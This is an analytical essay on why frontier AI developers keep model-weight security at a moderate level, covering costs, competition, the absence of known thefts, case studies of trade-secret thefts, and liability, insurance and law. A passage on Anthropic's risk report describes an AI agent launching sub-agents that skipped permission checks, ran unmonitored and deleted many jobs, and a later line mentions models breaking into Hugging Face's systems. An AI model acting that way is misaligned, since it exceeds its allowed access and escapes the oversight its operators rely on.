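Better security may hurt developers more by slowing their research than by its expense. The hypothetical programme for stopping state attackers in the earlier example cost $10 billion a year, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen said better security would require companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these steps could slow the development of new models.

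Limiting access to the weights would slow some research, because some experiments require reading or changing them. Researchers without permission would have to ask a colleague to run the experiment or use a tool that returns only the results. Suppose 1,000 researchers each lose two hours a week this way. The company loses the work of 50 full-time researchers. If each costs $2 million a year, that is $100 million a year, or under 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

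Delaying releases could cost much more. If a new model would raise the company's sales by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost about $540 million in revenue. A company that releases several models a year could lose that amount several times over.

Cutting systems off from outside networks is hard because developers have to run their models for customers. They also use their own models heavily for programming and research, and AI agents doing this work often need to download software or read documentation. An isolated network would make the agents less useful unless staff checked and copied in whatever they needed. Stricter checks on suppliers could also delay new data centres while developers are short of computing power.

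Strict security might also drive some researchers away. A researcher who dislikes constant monitoring can move to a competitor and take along knowledge of the company's methods, so tighter protection of the weights could make the company's ideas leak faster. Other researchers might instead prefer a company that protects dangerous models properly, and nobody seems to have measured how many would leave.

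Developers can tolerate some delay. In December 2026 Anthropic postponed its next large pre-training run until at least January 2027, EconoTimes reports. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. A company that accepts a two-week wait for each new model could probably accept a few days for security checks, though permanent isolation would be a much bigger change.

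### Falling behind a rival

A delay hurts a company more when its competitors aren't delayed too. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead, in line with Brundage's estimate, and adopts security that slows its research by 10%. It would lose about five weeks of progress a year, so its lead would be gone after two and a half years. If every developer slowed down by 10%, the leader would stay ahead.

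The $10 billion programme cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%, so it is worth buying for any company that would lose more than about $67 billion from a theft. If a company that bought it alone also lost $5 billion a year in profit to a faster rival, the full cost would be $15 billion a year and the threshold would rise to $100 billion.

In this example, where all the figures are invented, two identical developers would each lose $80 billion from a theft. The programme would save each of them $12 billion a year on average. The table compares each outcome with what happens if neither company buys the programme.

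| What the developers do | Yearly result for this developer |
|---|---|
| Neither buys the programme | $0 |
| Both buy it | gains $2 billion |
| This developer buys it and its rival does not | loses $3 billion |
| The rival buys it and this developer does not | gains $5 billion |

Both companies would be better off if both bought the programme. But each does better by not buying it, whatever its rival does, so neither buys it. An enforceable agreement would solve this prisoner's dilemma, and signing it would be in each company's own interest.

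That reason applies only if a theft would cost each company between $67 billion and $100 billion. Above $100 billion, a company would buy the programme without an agreement. Below $67 billion, it would lose money by buying the programme even if its rival did too, and only the harm to outsiders could justify the cost. The earlier estimates are $5 billion or less for the private loss from a state's secret use of a released model, and $18 billion to $110 billion for the loss from theft of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. An agreement might therefore persuade developers to protect their most advanced unreleased models, but it probably wouldn't persuade them to keep paying after release.

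The $5 billion in lost profit also matters less to the public than to the company, because most of it would go to other companies. It is therefore a poor reason for society to accept weaker security. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China would disagree if the company that gained were Chinese.

Security at a single company may also protect the public less than it appears to. Suppose each of the two developers has a 20% chance a year of losing its weights to a state. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 36%. That chance falls to 24% if only one company buys the programme, and to about 10% if both do. The first company's programme would achieve even less against a state that would accept either company's model, because the state would move its hackers to the weaker target.

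### Promises that depend on competitors

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

One of Anthropic's recommendations, Mowshowitz reports, is for the industry to ensure that theft of model weights does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's own protections do not cover such insiders. The company therefore accepts that the public needs more protection than it provides, and under its policy the size of that gap depends partly on its rivals.

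Anthropic promises to do less on its own. Its policy requires it to publish goals and grade its own progress towards them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by April 2026 the company had begun work on two "moonshot R&D" projects, part of a plan to find much stronger ways to protect information. Anthropic removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees and the board can read the full text, so they can notice if the company quietly misses a goal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that even the policy's formal commitments bind the company to much.

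Google and OpenAI have also said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections benefit society much less if only one company has them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

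Both leading developers have since asked for rules or agreements that would cover their competitors. OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of AI development, partly so that security can improve faster than the models do. The prisoner's dilemma would predict these requests, since each company would gain from security that also slowed its rivals. But asking for a rule that may never pass commits a company to little, and neither request specifies SL4.

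### Why the level is still low

Developers could be at SL3 because they spend too little, because better protection is not yet available at any price, or because it would cost more than it is worth.

If developers spend too little on security, they are probably leaving out measures that already exist and work. Rosen's claim that neither company fully meets SL3 is the strongest evidence that they are leaving out such measures, because SL3 requires measures that are known and within a large company's means. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more". Anthropic's February report also explained the lack of protection against states by saying it would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

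Developers can also move quickly when they decide to. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies' switch to newer encryption had been several years away until the discoveries of late 2026. Changing encryption probably slows research much less than isolating a network does, so this doesn't show that they could reach SL4 as quickly.

If money cannot yet buy better protection, companies that spend generously should still be below SL4, and they should put some of the money into inventing new methods. Anthropic's moonshot projects fit this explanation. So does its statement that no developer can stop states, although developers would also end up at the same level if they all faced the same weak incentive. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, but it did not say that about SL4. Companies also lack some things they cannot buy.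 Rosen thinks they need classified information about threats and specialised help from the government.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why the company expects weight security to become harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. And as developers make it harder to copy a model through distillation or to use it without checks, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A company could therefore spend more on security every year and still stay at SL3.

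If the low level of security is a sensible limit, the missing measures should cost more than they would save everyone, including outsiders. Experts who count the harm to the public should then tend to think that developers have done enough. Rosen and Neuberger think they haven't, but neither would pay for the measures, and the newspaper accounts don't compare costs and benefits. The companies' requests for an industry standard above SL3 also count against this explanation, because a developer that thought SL3 was the right level for society would have little reason to make them.

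The reason developers fall short probably depends on the security level. SL5 may be beyond any company's reach for now. Companies that still fall short of SL3 are probably spending too little or growing too fast for their security teams to keep up. For SL4, the evidence suggests a mixture of technical difficulty and reluctance to slow down when rivals don't. It would help to know how far a developer could get in two or three years if its rivals had to meet the same standard. If it could reach SL4 without much delay to its research, then the main obstacles are money and competition.

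### What the lack of a known theft shows

The accounts of the December reviews describe a weakness but no actual theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the leaks that RAND counted involved other companies. This evidence does not show that the leading developers' security is good enough.

The conclusion is reasonable for thieves who would soon attract attention, such as a criminal who published a stolen model or a rival that sold one. Nobody seems to have published or sold a stolen copy of a leading American model, which suggests that the existing controls work against such thieves or that few of them have tried.

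It is much weaker evidence about states, which would keep a theft secret, and the developer might not notice one. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors never reached the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks.

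*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, which involved the company's own software. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and no system monitored them. Anthropic found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. It would not have had that clue if an intruder had copied files without deleting anything.

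The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence of low risk if most thefts stay secret. As a rough calculation, suppose three developers each had a 20% chance a year of losing their weights over three years. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none would be only about 13%, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that the true risk was lower. If only one theft in four became public, the chance would be about 63%. In that case, someone who initially thought yearly risks of 20% and 2% were equally likely should still put the chance of the higher risk at about 40% after three years without a reported theft.

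## Other firms whose value sits in something that can be stolen

There is no known theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the closest comparison is with companies in other industries that depend on something a thief can copy or carry off. If owning such an asset were enough to bring strong security, we would expect these companies to have guarded theirs well, at least when they would bear the loss themselves. Five thefts between 2011 and 2025 give a rough test.

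### A turbine supplier and its biggest customer

American Superconductor, now AMSC, makes software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. In early 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer, had contracts to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC. According to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the manufacturer instead stole the software by persuading the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to join Sinovel and bring the source code. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Sinovel later put software built from the stolen code into turbines in Massachusetts.

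A federal court found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million. Its shares lost over $1 billion in value, and almost 700 people, more than half its workforce, lost their jobs. The theft harmed these workers only by harming the company. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found. It also agreed to pay $850,000 to other victims, whom the law firm Orrick identifies as wind turbine operators in Massachusetts.

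AMSC had strong reasons to protect the code, but whatever its other defences, one employee could still send it across the Atlantic on his own.

Like a developer whose weights leak, AMSC kept the original and lost money because someone else could use the copy. But AMSC lost so much because the thief was its biggest customer and stopped paying. A rival with a stolen model would have to win over the developer's customers before it could do similar damage.

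AMSC's experience was also unusual. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) examined share prices for every listed company that US federal prosecutors had named as a victim in a criminal trade-secrets case, and found a small effect. The earlier upper estimate of $110 billion for the theft of an unreleased model therefore looks too high, since it relied on the Council of Economic Advisers' average for only five thefts.

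### An exchange that lost $1.5 billion

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange, which holds digital money for its customers. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from it, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025). Benjamin reports in *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* that the hackers got around the safeguards by imitating the interface of Safe Wallet, the software Bybit used to control its funds. Bybit borrowed from other exchanges to cover the shortfall and stayed open.

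Bybit's incentive was stronger than an AI developer's. It lost the money that was stolen, whereas a developer whose weights are copied still has them, and any exchange would notice $1.5 billion missing. Bybit also had plenty of warning. In December 2024 the FBI (2024) blamed the same group for taking $308 million from another exchange, Bitcoin.DMM.com. CryptoRank's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit* puts North Korea's total takings at more than $1.3 billion in 2024, about twice the 2023 figure.

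Exchanges therefore had a lot to lose, and North Korea's state hackers repeatedly stole from them. They may still have spent too little on security. But it is also possible that they bought all the protection that was worth its price and the hackers were skilled enough to get past it.

Bybit bore nearly all of the direct financial loss. The theft also endangered outsiders, because analysts believe that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on its nuclear weapons programme. Nobody can say how much the extra $1.5 billion added to the danger, and Bybit had no commercial reason to consider it.

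### A chipmaker that caught its own staff

The best example of self-interest working is TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. One of its engineers left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC manufacturing equipment, and asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's newest processes, hoping to help his new employer win more orders.

The engineers used simple methods. In August 2023 a TSMC engineer opened a secret file on his work laptop in a meeting room at the company's headquarters and let a visitor photograph the screen, according to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*. In May 2025 another engineer did much the same at home, using remote access. A third borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password to reach files on next-generation chips.

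TSMC's monitoring detected abnormal access to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint in July 2025 (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*), almost two years after the visit to headquarters. The former engineer's ten-year sentence became final in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The court ordered Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary to pay TSMC NT$100 million, about $3 million.

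TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron, a supplier rather than a competitor. If so, neither TSMC nor anyone else lost much. But TSMC had settled with Tokyo Electron and still needs its equipment, so it had some reason to play down the damage. In another case, about an older process, TSMC described the possible harm as more serious. Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026) summarized TSMC's argument that a competitor with the documents could copy TSMC's successes, learn much faster and cause a loss that is hard to express in money.

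A later case is closer to the threat from states. In July 2026, prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees with stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China, according to Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 documents. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that the case grew out of an inquiry into a suspected spy network with links to the Chinese military. If the allegations are true, good monitoring did not stop every insider from copying files.

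Model weights are much harder to take this way. A photograph of a full screen might capture 5,000 characters, so copying a two-terabyte model would take about 400 million photographs. Limits on how fast data can leave the network would also slow down someone with a borrowed password.

### Security tokens as a way into a weapons company

TSMC's thief wanted to sell more equipment to TSMC, but the people who broke into RSA in 2011 seem to have cared little about RSA itself. RSA, then owned by the data-storage group EMC, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a changing number. Employees type the number when logging in, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Dark Reading's *RSA breach leaves customers bracing for worst* reported that RSA had more than 70% of the market for such two-step logins and had shipped about 25 million devices.

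On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information about its SecurID login tokens. Its parent company, EMC, told investors it did not expect a material effect on its business, according to the security company Sophos. In May, hackers used the stolen information to attack Lockheed Martin, the US weapons manufacturer. Lockheed said it had stopped them and they had taken no data, according to Converge Digest's *RSA Comments on SecureID Breach* (2011). RSA confirmed the connection in a letter to customers on 6 June, 81 days after the first announcement. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) reports that RSA then offered them new tokens.

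The breach cost EMC $66 million, according to CRN's *RSA SecureID Breach Costs EMC $66 Million*. EMC suspected that the thieves wanted information about defence contractors and government organisations, not financial data. RSA called the attack extremely sophisticated, a description most companies in its position would give. But RSA evidently found something to improve, because part of the $66 million went on strengthening its own systems.

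EMC probably bore most of the measurable loss, because Lockheed stopped the attack. If Lockheed had failed, the theft of weapons designs could have cost the United States far more than $66 million, and EMC would have paid little of it. Customers also had to replace their tokens and guess how exposed they were for almost three months. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University website, criticized RSA for telling customers too little about the problem.

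Like the thieves who stole from RSA, a spy agency might steal a model to attack someone else. But RSA's customers were better off than the victims of a stolen model would be, because RSA wanted to keep them, knew who they were and could send them new tokens, whereas a developer can't recall a stolen model.

### Hacking tools for sale

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence company L3Harris, is most like an AI developer in the harm its products could do to third parties. It finds unknown flaws in software, builds tools to exploit them, and sells those tools to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

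Between April 2022 and August 2025, Peter Williams took at least eight components of these tools from Trenchant's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker. He became Trenchant's general manager during that time. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

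Trenchant had many reasons to be careful, including government customers who wanted its tools kept secret. Yet it learned of the thefts from the FBI, which told it in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, as Zetter writes in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The company then gave Williams oversight of the internal investigation, but he went on stealing, and the investigation ended with the firing of one of his subordinates.

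Williams told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that amount, but the judge ordered $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. The companies submitted their own estimates under seal, so the true loss could be higher or lower.

Williams had agreed to sell all eight tools for about a ninth of what he estimated two of them were worth. He did so while earning more than $2.25 million from his job. A frontier developer can't assume that high salaries will keep its staff honest, or that a buyer would have to pay a thief anything close to the model's value.

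The harm to outsiders is harder to measure. The US Treasury said the broker had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer answered that they were commercial products and that his client had picked the ones he thought least likely to cause harm.

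Another leak shows more clearly what can happen when such tools escape. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that L3Harris probably designed the tools in Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, Google's researchers saw a surveillance company's customer use it in February 2025. Suspected Russian spies used it through Ukrainian websites in July, and by December it was spreading through fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that nobody has established how Coruna leaked, so Williams may have had nothing to do with it.

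Coruna could not hack iPhones running software released after December 2023, and Apple had fixed most or all of the flaws it used. By 2025 it was probably worth little to a Western intelligence agency, but criminals could still use it against people who had not updated their phones. An outdated stolen model could similarly stay dangerous.

### Who lost, and how good the security was

The table sorts the five cases by who bore the loss and how strong the security was. The security entries are judgements based on how each theft happened, because none of these companies has published a full account of its defences.

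| Company | Owner's loss | Loss to others | Did the owner bear most of it? | Was security strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | More than $550 million | $850,000 for other victims; almost 700 jobs | Yes | Not against an insider |
| Bybit | About $1.5 billion | Possible funding for nuclear weapons | Yes, in money | Not against a state |
| TSMC | Apparently small; $3 million in compensation | None known | Yes | Fairly, but slow to catch insiders |
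| RSA | $66 million | New tokens for customers; a failed attack on Lockheed | Probably, but only because the attack failed | Not against this attacker |
| Trenchant | Between $11 million and $35 million on public estimates | Hacking tools in unauthorized hands | Probably not | Not against an insider |

AMSC, Bybit and TSMC each stood to bear most of the loss from a theft, but only TSMC's security looks fairly strong, so a large private loss doesn't guarantee good protection. Trenchant, whose tools threatened outsiders most, also handled its theft worst, as people who worry about harm to outsiders would expect. But with only five cases, that could easily be a coincidence.

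Insiders carried out the thefts at AMSC, TSMC and Trenchant. A rule like Anthropic's, which requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, might have stopped the AMSC engineer, who worked alone. It would have been less useful against Williams at Trenchant, who could influence the investigation and whose job gave him the kind of lasting access that Anthropic's protections do not cover.

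### The thefts that nobody hears about

These five cases are known because a thief succeeded and someone found out. Companies that kept thieves out are missing from the list, which makes security at companies with valuable secrets look worse than it is.

Suppose 1,000 companies each depend on one secret, and 900 of them guard it well and have a 1% chance of having it stolen in a year, while the other 100 guard it badly and have a 10% chance. On average, thieves will steal from nine of the well-guarded companies and ten of the badly guarded ones. Someone who studied only the thefts would think that about half of the companies had poor security, when the true share is a tenth.

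Detection has the opposite effect, because companies with good security are more likely to notice a theft. Suppose well-guarded companies suffer nine thefts and notice six, while badly guarded companies suffer ten and notice two. If the public hears only of the thefts that were noticed, poor security will seem to explain a quarter of thefts instead of about half.

Hidden thefts may be common. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *2018 Trade Secrets Year in Review* cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which 65% of 634 IT security professionals believed that competitors knew their companies' trade secrets, though some were surely wrong. It also cites a survey by the data-security company Code42 in which 72% of chief executives admitted to taking intellectual property from a previous employer. Few of those cases are likely to have reached court.

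The known cases also probably exaggerate the share of the harm that falls on owners. AMSC and Bybit could hardly have missed the thefts, but secret copying by a foreign government harms the owner least and is the hardest kind of theft to notice.

### Do companies with valuable secrets suffer more breaches?

Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) avoided part of this problem by starting with companies instead of thefts. They studied about 7,500 companies over nine years, using the annual reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator. About a third of the reports mentioned that the company had trade secrets, usually without describing them. Companies that mentioned secrets were on average about 30% more likely to suffer a cyber breach afterwards, according to the American Accounting Association. If the other companies had a 2% chance of a breach each year, for example, theirs would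 be 2.6%.

Ettredge thinks the disclosures help attackers choose targets. He told Diepenbrock (2018), in *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, that disclosure pleases investors but also helps competitors and hackers, and that managers need to weigh the benefit against the risk. If he is right, the companies' extra reason to protect themselves did not offset the extra attention from thieves.

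That would not prove that they spent too little. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the best level of spending rises more slowly than the possible loss, and when a secret attracts more attempts at theft, some will succeed even against sensible security. Companies with secrets may also watch their networks more closely and so find more of their breaches. Or they may differ from other companies in ways that attract hackers regardless of what their annual reports mention.

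The disclosure matters little for frontier developers, because everyone already knows their weights are valuable. But the link between secrets and breaches was strongest among younger companies, companies with fewer employees and those in more competitive industries. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and compete hard. The result applies quite well to Anthropic if young companies had more breaches because they grew faster than their security teams could manage, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic, which has plenty of money, if they had more because they could not afford good security.

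## Whether law, insurance and government pressure make developers pay for outside harm

A foreign agency that stole a released model and used it secretly would cost a developer of Anthropic's size at most about $5 billion. If stopping states costs $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example, the developer will pay for that security only if it expects to lose at least about $67 billion from a theft. The other $62 billion would have to come from harm to outsiders that the developer is made to pay for. If the thief used the model for attacks that did $500 billion of damage, the developer would have to bear about 12% of it. Lawsuits, insurance premiums, fines and government orders can all shift some of the damage to the developer, but at present they shift much less than 12%.

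### Suing the developer for a thief's crime

If a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could rarely collect anything from the thief, who might work for a foreign government. It could instead sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused its loss.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it refuses a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The $10 billion programme cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points, so if a theft did outsiders $500 billion of harm, the programme would save them an average of $75 billion a year. A developer that refused it would be negligent under Hand's formula. A court that could apply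 the formula perfectly would close the security gap, because the formula includes the losses that the developer ignores.

Arguing that other developers also do not plan for attacks by states would be a poor defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. A developer would do better to argue that no available protection would have stopped the attacker, since RAND's experts disagreed about whether any would.

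The victim also has to prove causation. The thief's crime can defeat the claim, because courts may treat it as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the victim's injury. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertilizer they believed was in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1998, partly because it regarded the bombers' crime as a superseding cause.

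A careless owner can still be liable for harm a thief causes if the crime was foreseeable. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in an alley with the key in the ignition, and a thief stole it and ran over a pedestrian. A federal appeals court in Washington held the truck's owner liable because the driver had broken a local law requiring vehicles to be locked, which the court thought was meant to protect the public. Illinois's requirement to protect model weights, which starts in January 2027, might help a victim make the same argument. But many American courts have refused to hold owners liable for what car thieves do, so the result would be hard to predict.

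Developers' own warnings make it harder for them to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Lucas (2026) predicts in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* that the phrase will turn up in litigation. Anthropic has also said publicly that its protections do not cover attacks by states. Lawyers could use both statements against it, which gives every developer a reason to publish less about its weaknesses.

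Even a strong case needs evidence that the attacker used stolen weights. Suppose one theft in four becomes known, investigators can trace half of the resulting harm to the stolen model, and victims win one case in five. The developer would then expect to pay 2.5% of the harm, or $12.5 billion of the $500 billion, which is about a fifth of the missing $62 billion. All three rates are guesses, and the win rate may be too high.

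### What new federal laws would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act above two rival bills in Congress. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would suit the accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is poorly suited to theft, because a thief who tells a stolen model to attack a power company intends the attack, and the developer has no control over that copy. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that makes developers liable for harm from weights they failed to protect.

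The bill's other provisions may matter more for security. Its sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take 18 months to start and that only one Republican has backed the bill.

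Other proposals would make lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue in federal court over harm to businesses and consumers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a third draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. A duty of care would settle one part of a negligence case, but the victim would still have to prove that the thief's crime did not break the causal link between the developer's negligence and the harm.

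*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped liability provisions from its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* raises the question of whether the companies best able to find and reduce a risk should carry more of the responsibility. For stolen weights, the answer seems fairly clearly to be yes, since the hospitals and power companies that might be harmed can do nothing to guard them.

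### A $5 trillion harm and a $1 trillion company

Even if lawmakers removed all these obstacles and developers had to pay for every dollar of harm, the largest disasters would cost more than any developer has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a defendant takes too little care because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

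The table covers a company worth $1 trillion and a security measure that costs $8 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous theft from 1% to 0.5%. It leaves out the company's own losses from the theft. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm to others however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless.

| Harm to others | Yearly saving for the public | Saving for the company under strict liability | Saving for the company under negligence |
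|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

In the top two rows, the measure costs more than it saves the public, so no company should buy it and no court should find a company negligent for refusing. In the bottom row, the measure costs $8 billion and would save the public $25 billion. The company still refuses under strict liability because it can lose at most $1 trillion, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves it only $5 billion in expected losses.

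Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive here. A company that buys the measure has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if a theft happens, so it avoids the entire 1% annual chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected saving of $10 billion a year. Shavell found that negligence can make a company take proper care even when it could not pay for all the harm, as long as it has enough assets. If the measure cost $12 billion a year, the public would still want it, but the company would refuse it under either rule.

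The comparison favors negligence by assuming that courts would always find a careless company liable. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives and carries strict liability. Victims would then not have to argue about what counts as reasonable security. But by Shavell's reasoning, strict liability would give developers a weaker incentive than negligence to prevent the largest disasters.

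A developer's market value also overstates what it could pay, because the profits behind it would shrink if customers left after such a disaster.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a company pay for poor security before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer offered $10 billion of cover for harm to outsiders and every theft led to a full payout. The insurer would have to charge at least $2 billion a year if the annual chance of theft were 20%, and at least $500 million if the developer had cut the chance to 5%. Improving its security would save the developer $1.5 billion a year in premiums, whether or not anyone ever learned of a theft.

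For premiums alone to justify the $10 billion programme, the policy would have to cover about $67 billion, and a developer with poor security would pay more than $13 billion a year for it. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, estimated worldwide premiums for all cyber insurance at roughly $16 billion in 2025.

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to pay after a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its current policy might be insufficient (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

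Developers' insurance cover looks small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would be 0.06% of a $500 billion harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Companies make such promises to businesses they have contracts with, and a stranger attacked by someone who stole model weights would have no such contract.

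Ordinary cyber insurance mainly pays a company's own costs after a break-in and the claims of people whose data leaked. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that badly damage a country's ability to function. An attack that used stolen weights against a power grid could well fall under that exclusion.

Shavell's argument explains part of the shortage. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against it, because much of the premium would cover compensation it would otherwise never have to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Shavell thought this would help if insurers could check how careful a company was, but could make companies less careful if insurers could not.

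The United States has handled a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor's operator pays into a pool of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI developers would give OpenAI a reason to care about Anthropic's security, since OpenAI would pay part of the damages after a theft from Anthropic. It would also reduce the concern that rivals can save money by doing less on security. But nuclear operators do not pay for harm above the pool's limit, so AI developers under the same arrangement would still not account for the full harm of the largest disasters.

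### What California and the European Union require

SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not specify which attackers the protection must stop, so a company that promises SL3 can comply.

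The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, state laws on frontier AI cap fines at between $1 million and $3 million, while a federal draft of June 2026 would have allowed $1 million per violation per day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies this draft as the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Under this draft, a violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million, enough to pay for several of the measures a developer needs to reach SL3.

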